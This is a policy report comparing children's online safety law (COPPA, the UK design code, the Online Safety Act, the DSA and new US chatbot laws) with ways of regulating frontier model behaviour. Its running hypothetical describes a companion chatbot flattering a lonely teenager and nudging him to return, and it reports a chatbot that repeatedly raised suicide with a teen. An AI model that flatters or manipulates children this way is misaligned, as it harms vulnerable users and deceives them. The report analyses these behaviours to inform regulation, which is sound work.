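# Lessons from Children's Online Safety Law for Regulating Frontier Model Behavior

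## What does children's online safety law cover, and what is a behavioral duty on an AI model?

Children's online safety law consists of the statutes, regulations and official codes that govern how companies treat young people on websites, apps, games and, more recently, AI chatbots. Most of these laws protect everyone under 18, though the oldest protects children under 13. The field began as privacy law in the United States in the late 1990s and later grew to cover how products are designed and the risks children face when using them.

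Children's online safety law takes its basic idea from physical goods. *Towards Digital Safety by Design for Children* (Molnar and Robinson, 2024), a report for the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, compares digital services with car seats and playgrounds. People expect their makers to design them for safety and to recall them when they prove dangerous. Experts convened by the OECD in 2023 likewise concluded that the burden of safety in digital services should not lie with children or their parents.

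Since 2025, legislators have applied this idea to what AI systems say. A law that forbids a chatbot from flattering a child regulates how an AI model behaves, and many people who want oversight of the most capable AI systems also want to regulate model behavior.

### Three families of law

Children's privacy law governs what a company may do with a child's data. The main American example, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), applies to online services that target children under 13 and to services whose operators know they are collecting data from a child that young. A drawing app for eight-year-olds must notify parents and obtain their verifiable consent before it collects a child's email address. The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) also lets parents review the data, have it deleted and stop further collection. COPPA does not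 regulate what the app shows or says to the child.

Age-appropriate design codes deal with how a company builds a product. *Age appropriate design* (2022), a code from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, sets 15 standards for services that children are likely to use, including services meant mainly for adults. One standard requires a map or messaging app to leave location tracking off unless the company can show a compelling reason to turn it on. If a child makes their location visible to others, that option must switch off when the session ends. The code explains what existing data protection law requires of services that children use and is not a separate law, but the regulator and the courts must take it into account.

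Online safety duties require companies to assess and reduce risks to their users. Under the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023*, a video-sharing service that children are likely to use must assess how likely they are to see harmful content, such as videos that encourage self-harm. The assessment covers the service's algorithms, its business model, and features such as autoplay. The company must then take proportionate measures against the risks it finds.

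The families overlap, and a single company may have to comply with all of them. UNICEF's *Keeping children safe online* (2025) compared platform laws in Australia, the EU, India, Kazakhstan, South Africa and the UK and found eight obligations that appear in at least half of them. The eight include safety or privacy by design, risk assessments, complaints procedures, transparency reports and age assurance (any method of establishing a user's age or age range).

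### From COPPA to the chatbot laws

Congress enacted COPPA in 1998, and the Federal Trade Commission's rule under it took effect in April 2000. The Commission revised the rule in 2013 and again in 2025, when it added biometric identifiers to the definition of personal information. Companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of the new provisions.

The UK design code took effect in September 2020, and companies have had to conform to it since a transition year ended on September 2, 2021. California copied the approach in 2022 with its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which the technology trade group NetChoice challenged in court before it could take effect. The UK has since put some of the code's principles into statute. According to the official business guide *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*, data protection law has required services since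 February 5, 2026 to take account of "children's higher protection matters" when they choose their safeguards.

Broader safety laws followed. The EU adopted its Digital Services Act (DSA) in October 2022. Article 28 requires online platforms open to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security, and it bars advertising based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor (Taylor Wessing, *European Commission guidelines on protection of minors under the Digital Services Act*, 2025). The UK Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023.

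Regulators have had to work out how far such laws extend to chatbots. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "Very Large Online Search Engine", a category with the DSA's strictest duties. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation requires risk assessment, mitigation, independent audits and data access for ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users. They expect many of the questions it raises to be answered only as the Commission's supervision proceeds.

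American states took a more direct approach and wrote laws specifically for chatbots. In 2025 Illinois banned AI systems from conducting therapy with clients, and Maine and Utah passed laws against presenting chatbots as human, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. California followed in October 2025 with a statute on companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations. Some general-purpose assistants fit that definition. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and a notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it is. By July 2026, 12 states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety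 bill*.

Two laws from the autumn of 2026 go much further. California's Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot. The chatbot mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as he did, according to the Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026), which campaigned for the bill. The bill became law on September 10, and its main duties begin on July 1, 2027. New York's governor signed that state's law on October 28, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The UK government also plans to require breaks in minors' chatbot sessions, according to MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026).

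### Frontier models, developers and operators

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarize a contract or keep a teenager company. Each law that regulates frontier models defines the term in its own way, often by the amount of computation used in training.

The developer is the company that trains a model. The operator is the company that makes a product built on the model available to users. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, while a toy company that puts another firm's model inside a talking bear is only an operator. (COPPA also uses the word "operator", but there it means whoever runs a website or online service.)

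The distinction determines who is responsible for a model's conduct. Adam's Law applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California, with exceptions for some universities and workplaces (CalMatters, 2026). New York's chatbot law also applies to the provider. New York's RAISE Act instead places disclosure duties on the developers of frontier models. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as the chatbot law, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The toy company can rewrite the bear's instructions and filter its replies, but if the model tends to flatter people because of how the developer trained it, the company may be unable to do much about the cause.

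A behavioral duty is a legal duty about what an AI system does or says in use. Adam's Law contains behavioral duties as well as duties about the data a company holds and the documents it files. An operator may not sell personal information that it gathers from a child through the chatbot (a data duty), and it must write a risk assessment (a document duty). It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from telling a child that it is conscious or expressing romantic interest in the child (behavioral duties).

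The boundary between limits on data and limits on behavior is not always sharp. New York's law, *S. 9051--B* (2026), bars chatbots from using health information that a minor shared in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before. This is a limit on data, but it would also restrict what a chatbot could say. For example, the chatbot could not bring up a panic attack that the minor described last week.

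### Process duties and outcome rules

Legislators can write a behavioral duty as a process duty or an outcome rule. A process duty requires a company to take steps, such as assessing a risk, reducing it and recording what it did, whatever the result. An outcome rule forbids or requires a stated result.

Suppose a lonely 14-year-old talks to a companion chatbot most evenings. One night he shares some song lyrics he wrote. The chatbot replies that they are the work of a genius and that nobody at his school can appreciate him. He comes back the next night for more praise. AI researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

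California's law addresses the case mainly through procedural requirements. Before releasing the chatbot, the operator must evaluate it for several kinds of harm, including "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child". It must describe its methods and, if it relied only on public benchmarks, justify running no other tests. It must then adopt and document measures that reasonably mitigate the risks, and an independent auditor must later examine its compliance. The law also requires an operator that admits children to take "reasonable measures" to prevent "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

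If the boy suffered actual harm and his parents sued, the court would have to consider the chatbot's reply about his lyrics, what the operator had tested for, and whether its safeguards were reasonable, so a careful operator could win even though its chatbot had flattered him. An operator that skipped the risk assessment would have broken the law whether or not its chatbot flattered anyone.

New York wrote an outcome rule, which makes it unlawful to provide minors with features that "generate outputs that engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". The state attorney general could offer a flattering reply itself as evidence of a violation, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $25,000. The law has no defense for an operator that took reasonable care, and it does not require a risk assessment. An operator with no safety paperwork complies with this clause as long as its product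 does not flatter children. Because the law prohibits "design features" that produce flattery, an operator might argue that one stray compliment is not a feature. That argument is harder to make because the statute covers features that produce flattery "at any point" during an interaction.

A company can satisfy a process duty with thorough paperwork and a mediocre product, and outsiders can't tell without access to the paperwork. An outcome rule is easier to check, since an investigator can talk to the chatbot, but its effect depends heavily on its wording. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection, told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are broadly worded or undefined. In Levy (2026), *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, she asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited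 behavior begins." If the lyrics are good and the chatbot says so, it is hard to tell from the statute whether that counts as flattery. California's qualifiers, "excessive" and "disproportionate to the context", protect honest praise better but require a judgment call in every disputed case.

Statutes often mix the forms. California's flattery clause specifies a result, but compliance depends on the operator's efforts. An earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of the listed harms to a minor. The legislature dropped that general duty before passage but kept the assessments, the audits and the list of specific behaviors.

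### The case for comparing the two fields, and a reason for doubt

Children's safety regulators and would-be regulators of frontier models face a similar problem. They want companies to control harms that come from profitable products and that the companies understand better than anyone else. A video app's engineers can measure how autoplay affects viewing time, and the company earns more when children watch longer. A chatbot company holds the conversation logs and test results, while a parent sees at most one child's account. Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored New York's law in the state senate, said AI companies had "profited from rolling out chatbots to underage consumers". The developer of a frontier model is in much the same position when it tests for dangerous behavior in a product it is eager to release. Children's regulators have spent more than two decades trying to get information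 from such companies and to change products against the companies' commercial interest, so the regulators' successes and failures are worth studying.

One doubt about the comparison is that a child using an app differs greatly from a model acting with no user present. An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, might work overnight on a company's software. There is nobody whose age the company could check and no parent to notify. If something goes wrong, the victims may be people who have never used the product.

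The new chatbot laws largely leave this situation out. Adam's Law exempts chatbots that an entity offers only to its own workforce, and New York exempts systems that a business uses for internal purposes. California covers only harms caused by a child's use of the chatbot. UNICEF gives a related reason why many jurisdictions treat AI regulation and platform regulation as separate fields. AI regulation usually concerns how companies develop, deploy and maintain the technology, while platform regulation concerns how users deal with content and with each other. UNICEF adds that the two overlap where platforms use AI.

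The difference matters more for some legal tools than for others. Adam's Law limits a child's session to one hour by default, which has no obvious counterpart for an agent that works overnight. A duty to test a model before release, record the results and let an outsider check them could apply to such an agent. It is less clear whether that duty would accomplish much, because testers would no longer have a particular kind of user or a settled list of harms to test for.

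## How does a design code turn a principle into product rules?

The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code takes a general principle of data protection law, that companies must use personal data fairly, and derives specific product rules from it, such as rules on the default settings for a child's account. Its treatment of "sticky" features such as autoplay and notifications shows how. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that the UK kept its own version of after Brexit, requires companies to process personal data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner". A recital adds that children merit specific protection because they may be less aware of the risks. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) reasoned that using a child's data in ways known to harm the child's wellbeing is unfair, and it included a standard against such use in the code.

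The ICO does not claim expertise in children's health, so it drew on advice from the UK's Chief Medical Officers. They had called for more research on screen-based activities and advised technology companies, in the meantime, to take a precautionary approach and "remove addictive capabilities". The ICO turned this advice into product rules. A video app should not use a child's data to start the next video automatically, and a game should not offer a child personalized rewards for playing longer.

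### Existing law supplies the penalties

Section 123 of the Data Protection Act 2018 required the ICO to write the code but attached no penalties to it. The ICO can punish a company only for breaching the GDPR or the UK's rules on cookies and electronic marketing. The code affects how the ICO and the courts apply those laws.

Suppose a messaging app makes children's profiles public by default. Article 25 of the GDPR bars companies from exposing personal data to an indefinite number of people unless the individual intervenes, so the ICO would look for a breach of that article. *Default privacy settings*, part of the ICO's audit toolkit, links weak defaults to possible breaches of Article 25 and of Article 5, which contains the fairness principle.

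A company may depart from the code and still comply with the GDPR, but the GDPR requires it to demonstrate that compliance. The ICO warns that this will be harder for companies that do not follow the code. The ICO is more willing to allow time for corrections when a company has a documented and reasoned case for its approach. Following the code is not a complete safe harbor, meaning that it does not automatically satisfy every GDPR duty. The ICO calls conformity "a key measure" of compliance, and the code leaves out some GDPR duties, such as reporting data breaches.

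### "Likely to be accessed by children"

The code applies to online services that process personal data and are "likely to be accessed by children", meaning anyone under 18. Parliament chose this wording because child protection regimes in other countries had covered only services designed for children, and not others that children used. The ICO reads "likely" as more probable than not. A company has to consider how much its service appeals to children and what it does to keep them out. If children already form a "substantive and identifiable user group", the code applies. A company that thinks the code doesn't apply to its service should record its reasons, with evidence such as market research. If a significant number of children use the service anyway, the company must either follow the code or reconsider its access restrictions.

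The provider of a popular AI assistant would struggle to argue that its service falls outside the code. According to *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, eight in 10 children use chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults. These figures cover chatbots as a whole, but the legal test applies to each service separately, so a coding tool sold only to businesses might still fall outside it.

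The code binds the company that provides the service, so the toy company with the talking bear must follow it even if it outsources the bear's online functions. How the code applies to the firm that supplied the model is less clear. ICO's *Data protection by design and by default* (updated February 2026) explains that Article 25 does not directly bind a supplier that only processes data for a customer or only sells it a product. The customer must check whether the product helps it comply. The code applies directly to a developer that runs its own assistant, but it affects a developer that only licenses its model mainly through what customers ask for.

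### What the 15 standards do

The standards fall into rough groups by function.

| Function | Standards | Example of a resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Set the aim and the process | Best interests of the child; data protection impact assessments; age appropriate application | A company assesses the risks to children before it launches a service |
| Limit the collection and use of data | Detrimental use of data; data minimization; data sharing | A map app stops tracking a child's location once the child closes the map |
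| Govern settings and interface design | Default settings; geolocation; profiling; nudge techniques | A music app keeps recommendations based on listening history off until the child turns them on |
| Inform children and help them use their rights | Transparency; policies and community standards; parental controls; online tools | An app that lets parents track a child shows the child a lit icon during tracking |
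| Extend the code to physical products | Connected toys and devices | A smart speaker lights up when it records |

Under four of the code's standards (default settings, data sharing, geolocation and profiling), the protective option applies unless the company can demonstrate "a compelling reason" for another choice, taking account of the child's best interests. The child, the parents and the regulator do not have to show that the company's preferred setting is harmful. Without such a rule, a company can switch on whatever suits it and leave users to find the control that turns it off.

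The standard on age appropriate application lets companies either establish users' ages with a certainty that suits the risk or give all users the same protections. Companies can therefore comply without identifying every child.

### Five standards applied to an AI assistant

Suppose the 14-year-old who shares his song lyrics with a chatbot is using a general-purpose assistant. It remembers earlier conversations and adapts its tone to what it has inferred about him. If he stays away for two days, it sends a message to his phone: "I've been thinking about your chorus."

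The best-interests standard requires the company to treat the boy's interests as "a primary consideration" when it designs the service, a phrase taken from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The company may still pursue a profit, but it must account for the child's interests wherever the two conflict. The ICO thinks commercial interests are unlikely to outweigh a child's right to privacy. Memory might spare the boy from explaining his dyslexia every time he wants help with homework. The two-day message is harder to defend because it most obviously benefits the company. The standard settles few disputes on its own, because a child's interest in safety can conflict with his interest in being free to develop his own views. It is more useful as the test for exceptions to the other standards.

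The company must also complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written assessment of the risks that a use of personal data creates and of the measures that reduce them. The GDPR requires one only where processing is likely to create a high risk. The ICO presumes that every service within the code meets this condition, so a company cannot skip the assessment by calling its product harmless. The DPIA has seven steps:

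1. **Identify the need.** The company starts early enough for the results to change the design. If it adds memory to an existing assistant, it will probably need to do a new assessment.
2. **Describe the processing.** It records the data it collects and infers, the likely ages of its users, and any profiling or nudges. It also lists the benefits it intends for children and the commercial interests it has taken into account.
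3. **Consult.** The ICO expects larger companies to seek the views of children and parents in most cases. A company that does not must record why.
4. **Assess necessity and proportionality.** The company would have to explain why the assistant needs a year of conversations and not a week's worth. It also explains how it conforms to each of the 15 standards.
5. **Assess the risks.** The ICO's list includes compulsive use, poor sleep, low self-esteem, loss of autonomy and the undermining of parents' authority.
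6. **Choose measures to reduce them.** The company might delete memories after a month or drop the two-day message.
7. **Record and sign off.** Someone approves each measure and accepts whatever risk remains. If the company overrules its data protection officer, it must explain why.

The ICO's template rates the likelihood of each harm as remote, possible or probable, and its severity as minimal, significant or severe. A small chance of serious harm can produce a high overall rating. If the company identifies a high risk and does not mitigate it, it must consult the ICO before going ahead. Publishing the document is "good practice" but not required, so the boy's parents may never see it.

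The default-settings standard requires "high privacy" from the start, because many children never change the settings they are given. A company need not offer a switch for data that its "core service" needs. The assistant has to process the lyrics to comment on them, but it doesn't have to remember them the following week. By the ICO's reasoning, memory is therefore optional and must stay off until the boy turns it on. The seller of a companion app could argue that memory is part of its core service, because a companion without memory would be a different product. The ICO says it will "look very carefully at any claims" of this kind, and the company would have to justify its position. A company must also preserve the boy's choices when it updates the software.

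*Five years of the Children's Code* (2026), from the children's digital rights charity 5Rights, cites research by Steve Wood, a former UK deputy information commissioner. Wood found that some platforms are moving from built-in protections toward tools that children or parents have to switch on. This weaker form of compliance makes families responsible for protection again, which the reversed presumption was meant to prevent.

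Profiling must also be off unless the company can show a compelling reason for it. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as interests, behavior or health. An assistant is profiling the boy if it infers that he is lonely and warms its tone in response. The ICO might accept profiling that identifies a disabled child's need for subtitles. The company must offer a separate switch for each type of profiling and cannot group them all under a purpose as vague as "providing a personalised service".

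The profiling standard also requires the company to have suitable measures to protect the boy from harmful effects after he turns the feature on. If it cannot put them in place, it must not let children activate the profiling at all. The two-day message is a problem under this condition because the ICO lists "timed notifications that respond to inactivity" among the practices that may be detrimental to children.

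Under the nudge standard, a company must not use nudge techniques to get children to hand over unnecessary data or weaken their privacy protections, even if it has a compelling reason. The ICO's examples include a large green "yes" beside a small "no", and a low-privacy option that takes one click when the alternative takes six. The ICO's *Children's code strategy progress update* (2025) reports that the platform BeFriend stopped nudging users to enable precise location sharing.

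With an AI assistant, the nudge may come from the model, which might tell the boy, "I'd understand your songs so much better if you let me remember them." The ICO counts slanted wording as a nudge technique, so the company could be in breach. A reviewer can read the fixed text of a button, but a model can phrase the same appeal differently in every conversation, so the company would have to test what the model says as well as inspect its screens.

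### Where the code stops

Now suppose the company turns off memory and profiling and sends no messages. The boy opens a new conversation and pastes in his lyrics, and the assistant calls them the work of a genius. The company has probably not breached the code. The ICO states that it "does not regulate content", and none of the standards deals with flattery, romantic talk or a chatbot's claims to be human.

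The ICO has one argument for regulating the chatbot's reply. It holds companies responsible for content they serve to children based on the children's personal data, even when other users made that content. It developed this position for recommendation systems, which use a child's history to choose videos. The chatbot's reply also draws on personal data, since the boy wrote the lyrics. The argument would be strong if the assistant praised him more because it had inferred that he was lonely. But if the developer's training made it flatter everyone, his data has little to do with the problem, and data protection law is a poor fit.

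A company's own promises can also bring its assistant's behavior under the code. The standard on policies and community standards requires companies to uphold their published rules, including content policies, and to have systems that put those rules into practice. If a company announces that its assistant will not flatter children and then does little to prevent it, the ICO could treat its use of the children's data as unfair. This is the closest the code comes to a behavioral duty, but it is a weak one because the company writes the rule and can withdraw it.

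The UK government has considered measures beyond data protection to address some of these problems. The technology department's *Summary of evidence document* (DSIT, 2026) describes a consultation that included possible age restrictions on AI chatbots and limits on addictive design features.

### Updates for AI

The ICO has not rewritten the standards to address AI. Its *Code standards* still lists all 15 in the wording of the 2022 edition. The ICO has changed its guidance on children's information to highlight the relevant standards and add case studies, according to an analysis on the legal news site Mondaq.

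Parliament has meanwhile changed the law on which the code is based. Section 81 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a duty to Article 25 to take "children's higher protection matters" into account. Those matters are how children can best be "protected and supported" when they use a service, that they may be less aware of risks and of their rights, and how their needs change with age.

Opinions differ on how much this adds. The law firm Stevens & Bolton thinks the matters reflect the code's core principles, and the ICO says that companies already conforming to the code are likely to comply. But the statutory text is much less detailed than the code. It does not mention default settings, profiling or nudges, and a duty to take something into account lets a company weigh it against cost. The phrase "protected and supported" could extend beyond privacy, though it appears in an article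 about data protection measures. 5Rights still wants the government to put the code itself into primary legislation, so it evidently thinks the Act falls short.

The ICO's February 2026 guidance includes an example in which a social media company adds an AI chat interface. Before launch, the company completes a data protection impact assessment and rigorous testing. It releases the feature to a small group first and expands access as it grows more confident in the feature's safety. Users can see how and why the chatbot generated a response, report problems and remove the feature. Much of this would suit any behavioral duty. But the company tests only for exposed personal information and for discrimination or harm "through using that information", so a chatbot that flattered everyone equally could pass.

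Linkomies, in *ICO updates AI plans for 2026/27*, reports that the ICO is developing a statutory code on AI and automated decision-making. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the regulator has also dealt directly with ten developers, which changed their data practices, and is now turning to agents. The ICO's Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance."

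5Rights' *The Age Appropriate Design Code can protect children from AI harms* argues that the existing code would provide much of the protection children need if the ICO enforced all of it. Companies would have to collect less data, set protective defaults and stop using profiles to manipulate children. The argument is persuasive for the assistant's memory and its two-day message, but less so for the flattering reply, which doesn't require a profile.

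### An AI code that follows the system's life cycle

Baroness Kidron, the founder of 5Rights, led the parliamentary debate on the UK's original code, according to ICO's *Background to the Children's Code*. In March 2025, 5Rights published its own *Children & AI Design Code*, which starts from the AI system instead of the data. It is voluntary and addresses companies that create, deploy or use AI systems that affect children. It keeps the DPIA's basic method of identifying, evaluating and reducing risks, but applies it to many more kinds of harm. Its five categories of risk are privacy, security, unfairness, harmful content and activity, and "capture".

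The AI code also covers a longer period than a DPIA. The company first assembles a team with the skills and authority to act, and states what the system is for. Later stages cover data, development, deployment and monitoring, with separate stages for transparency and for users' reports and redress. The last stage covers retiring the system. The team works through a checklist at each stage, and the finished system must meet nine criteria, including being safe, reliable, accountable and appropriate to children's development.

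In the case of the boy with the lyrics, the company examines what the assistant does with his data under the UK code. Under the AI code, the developer could look for the flattery while training the model, when it can still address the cause. A company that builds on the model could test for flattery again before release and monitor for it in use, and the boy's parents would have somewhere to report it. The 5Rights code makes the supply chain a consideration at every stage, so responsibility need not rest on the last company in it.

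No regulator enforces the code. 5Rights says its questions will lead to responsible design if companies answer them "directly and in good faith", but the code sets no penalty for careless answers. The criteria also leave much to the company's judgment. A team could decide that its assistant is "safe" after testing it for self-harm content, without checking how it responds to a lonely teenager's poetry. 5Rights hopes that governments will use the code as the standard for future regulation, which would give the ICO or another body the power to put these questions to companies.

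## How do online safety duties work, and why did they miss many chatbots?

Online safety duties require a company to look for ways its service could harm people and to reduce the risk, whether or not the harm involves personal data. In principle they could cover the flattering reply that the UK's design code misses, but the main British law, the Online Safety Act, left out many chatbots. Its duties apply only to certain types of service, and a chatbot that talks to one person at a time is often none of these.

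### From a duty of care to a statute

In the law of negligence, people owe a duty of care to those whom their carelessness could foreseeably hurt. A shopkeeper who leaves a wet floor unmarked may have to compensate a customer who slips. In 2018, Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, proposed extending this idea to social media companies in their work for the charity Carnegie UK Trust. They drew on British laws that make employers and occupiers of buildings responsible for people's safety. A regulator would supervise companies' compliance with the duty, so they would have to act before anyone was injured and sued them.

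Sir Jeremy Wright was the minister in charge when the government took up the proposal in its Online Harms White Paper of 2019. He told a House of Lords inquiry, the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), that he had chosen between a duty of care and a list of dos and don'ts. Woods and Perrin persuaded him that the duty was better, and he still thinks a list goes out of date almost as soon as it is written. Woods told the same hearing that online services are not neutral, because companies control the choices their designs offer users. She considers it legitimate to hold companies responsible for what they control.

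The Online Safety Act Network, which continues the Carnegie work, recommended the model to Australia's review of its online safety law. The model relies on a "competent, well-resourced regulator" to stop companies from dodging their responsibilities.

The Act became law on October 26, 2023. Parliament wrote a set of "duties of care" rather than one general duty, and tied each to particular types of service and, for the most part, to listed kinds of content.

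### The duties in order

Suppose a company runs a video-sharing app whose terms restrict it to adults. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, it must begin with a children's access assessment. The company may conclude that children have no access only if it uses age verification or age estimation that normally keeps them out, so a line in the terms of service is not enough. If children can get in, the company considers whether a significant number of them use the app, or whether an app of this kind is likely to attract a significant number. It must rely on evidence about who actually uses the app, regardless of who it was built for.

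A company that concludes the children's duties don't apply must repeat the assessment at least once a year, or sooner if it plans a relevant change or finds that its age checks have become less effective. If a company never carries out a first assessment, the law treats its service as one that children are likely to use.

The children's risk assessment comes next. Ofcom's *Protection of children duties under the Online Safety Act* (2026) sorts harmful content into three groups. "Primary priority" content is pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. "Priority" content includes bullying, violence and dangerous stunts. The last group covers any other content that presents "a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children". Ofcom has so far identified two examples: content about depression and content that stigmatizes body types.

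For each kind of content, the company estimates how likely children are to encounter it and how badly it could affect them, then rates the risk as negligible, low, medium or high. It starts from Ofcom's list of risk factors, such as recommendation systems and group messaging, and adds any it finds in its own evidence. It must consider different age groups separately and look at features that affect how much children use the app. If it finds content from the open-ended group, it must tell Ofcom what kind it is and how common it is.

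A company has three months after launch to complete this assessment, so a new service can reach children before anyone has assessed it. The design code is stricter because the ICO expects an assessment early enough to affect the design. Three months would be too long for a frontier model, which could reach millions of users in its first week.

The third step is to take safety measures. The *Online Safety Act 2023* requires "proportionate measures" to effectively mitigate the risks identified in the assessment. The video app must use systems designed to prevent children of any age from encountering primary priority content, and it needs highly effective age checks unless it bans that content for everyone. It must also protect children in at-risk age groups from other harmful content. Search engines have a weaker duty to minimize these risks. Whether a measure is proportionate depends on the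 findings of the risk assessment and on the company's size and capacity.

These are mainly process duties. If one child sees one self-harm video, the company has not necessarily broken the law, because Ofcom would examine whether its systems were adequate. Ofcom's codes of practice turn the general duty into specific measures, with more measures for riskier services. Every service should name a person accountable for children's safety. Further measures apply to services that have a medium or high risk for at least two kinds of harmful content, or more than 7 million monthly UK users.

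The *Online Safety Act 2023* also requires the company to keep records of its assessments and safety measures "in an easily understandable form". A company that departs from Ofcom's codes must explain how its own approach meets the duty. Most companies have to share these records only if Ofcom asks for them. Certain services that Ofcom places on a public register must send it their risk assessments and publish a summary of the findings.

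Finally, the company must keep its assessment up to date. Ofcom recommends a review every year, and the Act requires a new assessment before any significant change to the service's design or operation. If the video app wants to add livestreaming, the company must first assess the effect on children. A regulator applying this rule to an AI assistant would have to decide whether a new model counts as a significant change if the interface stays the same. It probably should, since a new model can alter every reply.

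### Ofcom's powers

Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its "qualifying worldwide revenue", whichever is greater. According to SCL's *Ofcom publishes approach for setting fees and maximum penalties* (2025), Ofcom counts global revenue only from the relevant parts of regulated services. If a company earns £10 billion in total but £500 million from its video app, the maximum fine for breaches on the app is £50 million, not £1 billion.

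Ofcom can also demand information from companies and punish those that don't provide it. In September 2026, it fined the pornography site Xgroovy £700,000 for inadequate age checks and another £30,000 for not answering an information request, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK online safety update* (2026).

Fines do little against a foreign site with no assets in the UK. Ofcom can instead ask a court for "business disruption measures", which cut off a site's British income or block it in the UK. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to the Lords committee, describes the limits of this power. Ofcom can start the process only while a breach continues, so a site can block British users to escape an order, then reopen later. Ofcom cannot get an order just because a company hasn't paid its fine, and an interim order requires about as much evidence as a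 full one. Griffiths suggests that Parliament might let Ofcom itself require urgent interim action.

Enforcement also started late because Ofcom had to write its codes first. Sir Ian Cheshire, Ofcom's chair, told MPs that "until you have the code you cannot measure the response against it" (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026). Woodhouse expects full implementation by mid-2027, more than three and a half years after the Act became law (*The Online Safety Act*, House of Commons Library, 2026).

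### The safe harbor in section 49

Section 49 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* gives companies a safe harbor: the law treats a company as complying with a duty if it takes the measures that a code recommends for that duty. This protects companies more than the design code does, because conforming to the design code is only good evidence of compliance. A company may choose other measures, but Ofcom must then consider whether those measures cover all the relevant areas of the service and protect users' privacy and freedom of expression.

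Because the codes carry this legal weight, they go through a slow procedure. Ofcom consults companies, victims, children's representatives and many others, then sends a draft to the secretary of state, who can order changes on limited grounds such as national security. Parliament normally has 40 days to reject the result. The latest round, which Murray (2026) announced on November 16 in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, amends four codes and adds a new one on technology that proactively looks for illegal content.

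Critics say the safe harbor lets companies do no more than the codes recommend. 5Rights Foundation's *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* (2025), a briefing that ten other organizations supported, noted that the draft children's code recommended 40 measures but didn't address all the risks in Ofcom's register, including livestreaming and content that disappears after a short time. Suppose the video app's assessment finds that disappearing videos expose children to violence, and the code has no measure for them. The company can follow the code, leave the feature unchanged and still count as compliant.

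Ofcom answered that it can recommend only measures whose impact it has assessed and found proportionate. The briefing objects that companies hold most of the evidence Ofcom would need. It also says Ofcom favored measures the industry had already tried and left out some that companies already use. If a code recommends less than a company already does, the company can cut back without legal risk. 5Rights Foundation's *Holes not fixed* reports that Ofcom broadly dismissed the fear of a "race to the bottom". The Online Safety Act Network quotes a later consultation in which Ofcom acknowledged the concern about unaddressed risks but described its approach as consistent.

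The argument for the safe harbor is that companies need to know in advance what the law requires. Smith (2026), an internet lawyer, treats this as a basic requirement of the rule of law in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*. The Act requires code measures to be clear and detailed enough for companies to understand what they involve. The Children's Commissioner for England had complained that the children's code read like "a technical document written for the companies", and Smith replied that a code is meant to be such a document.

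Certainty also matters to users, because a company that can't tell what the law requires has a reason to remove lawful posts. Most companies under the Act are small, and a hobby forum with two moderators can follow a checklist but can't design a safety program. Smith cites a government estimate of 25,000 British providers in scope, of which 80% had fewer than ten employees.

This is a good argument for detailed codes, but a weaker one for letting a company ignore a serious risk that it has itself recorded. Parliament could have protected companies only for the risks that a code addresses and kept the general duty for the rest. Large companies would have had less certainty, but they are also best able to find and fix unusual problems. Codes would leave more risks uncovered for frontier models, because developers often discover new behaviors before anyone has a tested remedy that a regulator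 could put in a code.

Wright and Woods both think Ofcom is partly responsible. Wright told the Lords committee that the Act allows more action than Ofcom is willing to take. Woods said the codes focus on measures the Act names, such as taking down content and checking ages, and that she had expected Ofcom to go further without explicit instructions. If she is right, a broad duty protects against new harms less than its designers hoped, because a cautious regulator will focus on the measures named in the law.

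### The EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's law combines a broad duty with more outside scrutiny. Article 28, on the protection of minors, applies to most online platforms that minors can use. Articles 34 and 35 apply only to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their providers must assess "systemic risks" at least once a year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must then adopt reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation. According to Lewis Silkin's summary, the risks include illegal content, harm to minors, and effects on physical and mental wellbeing, elections and fundamental rights.

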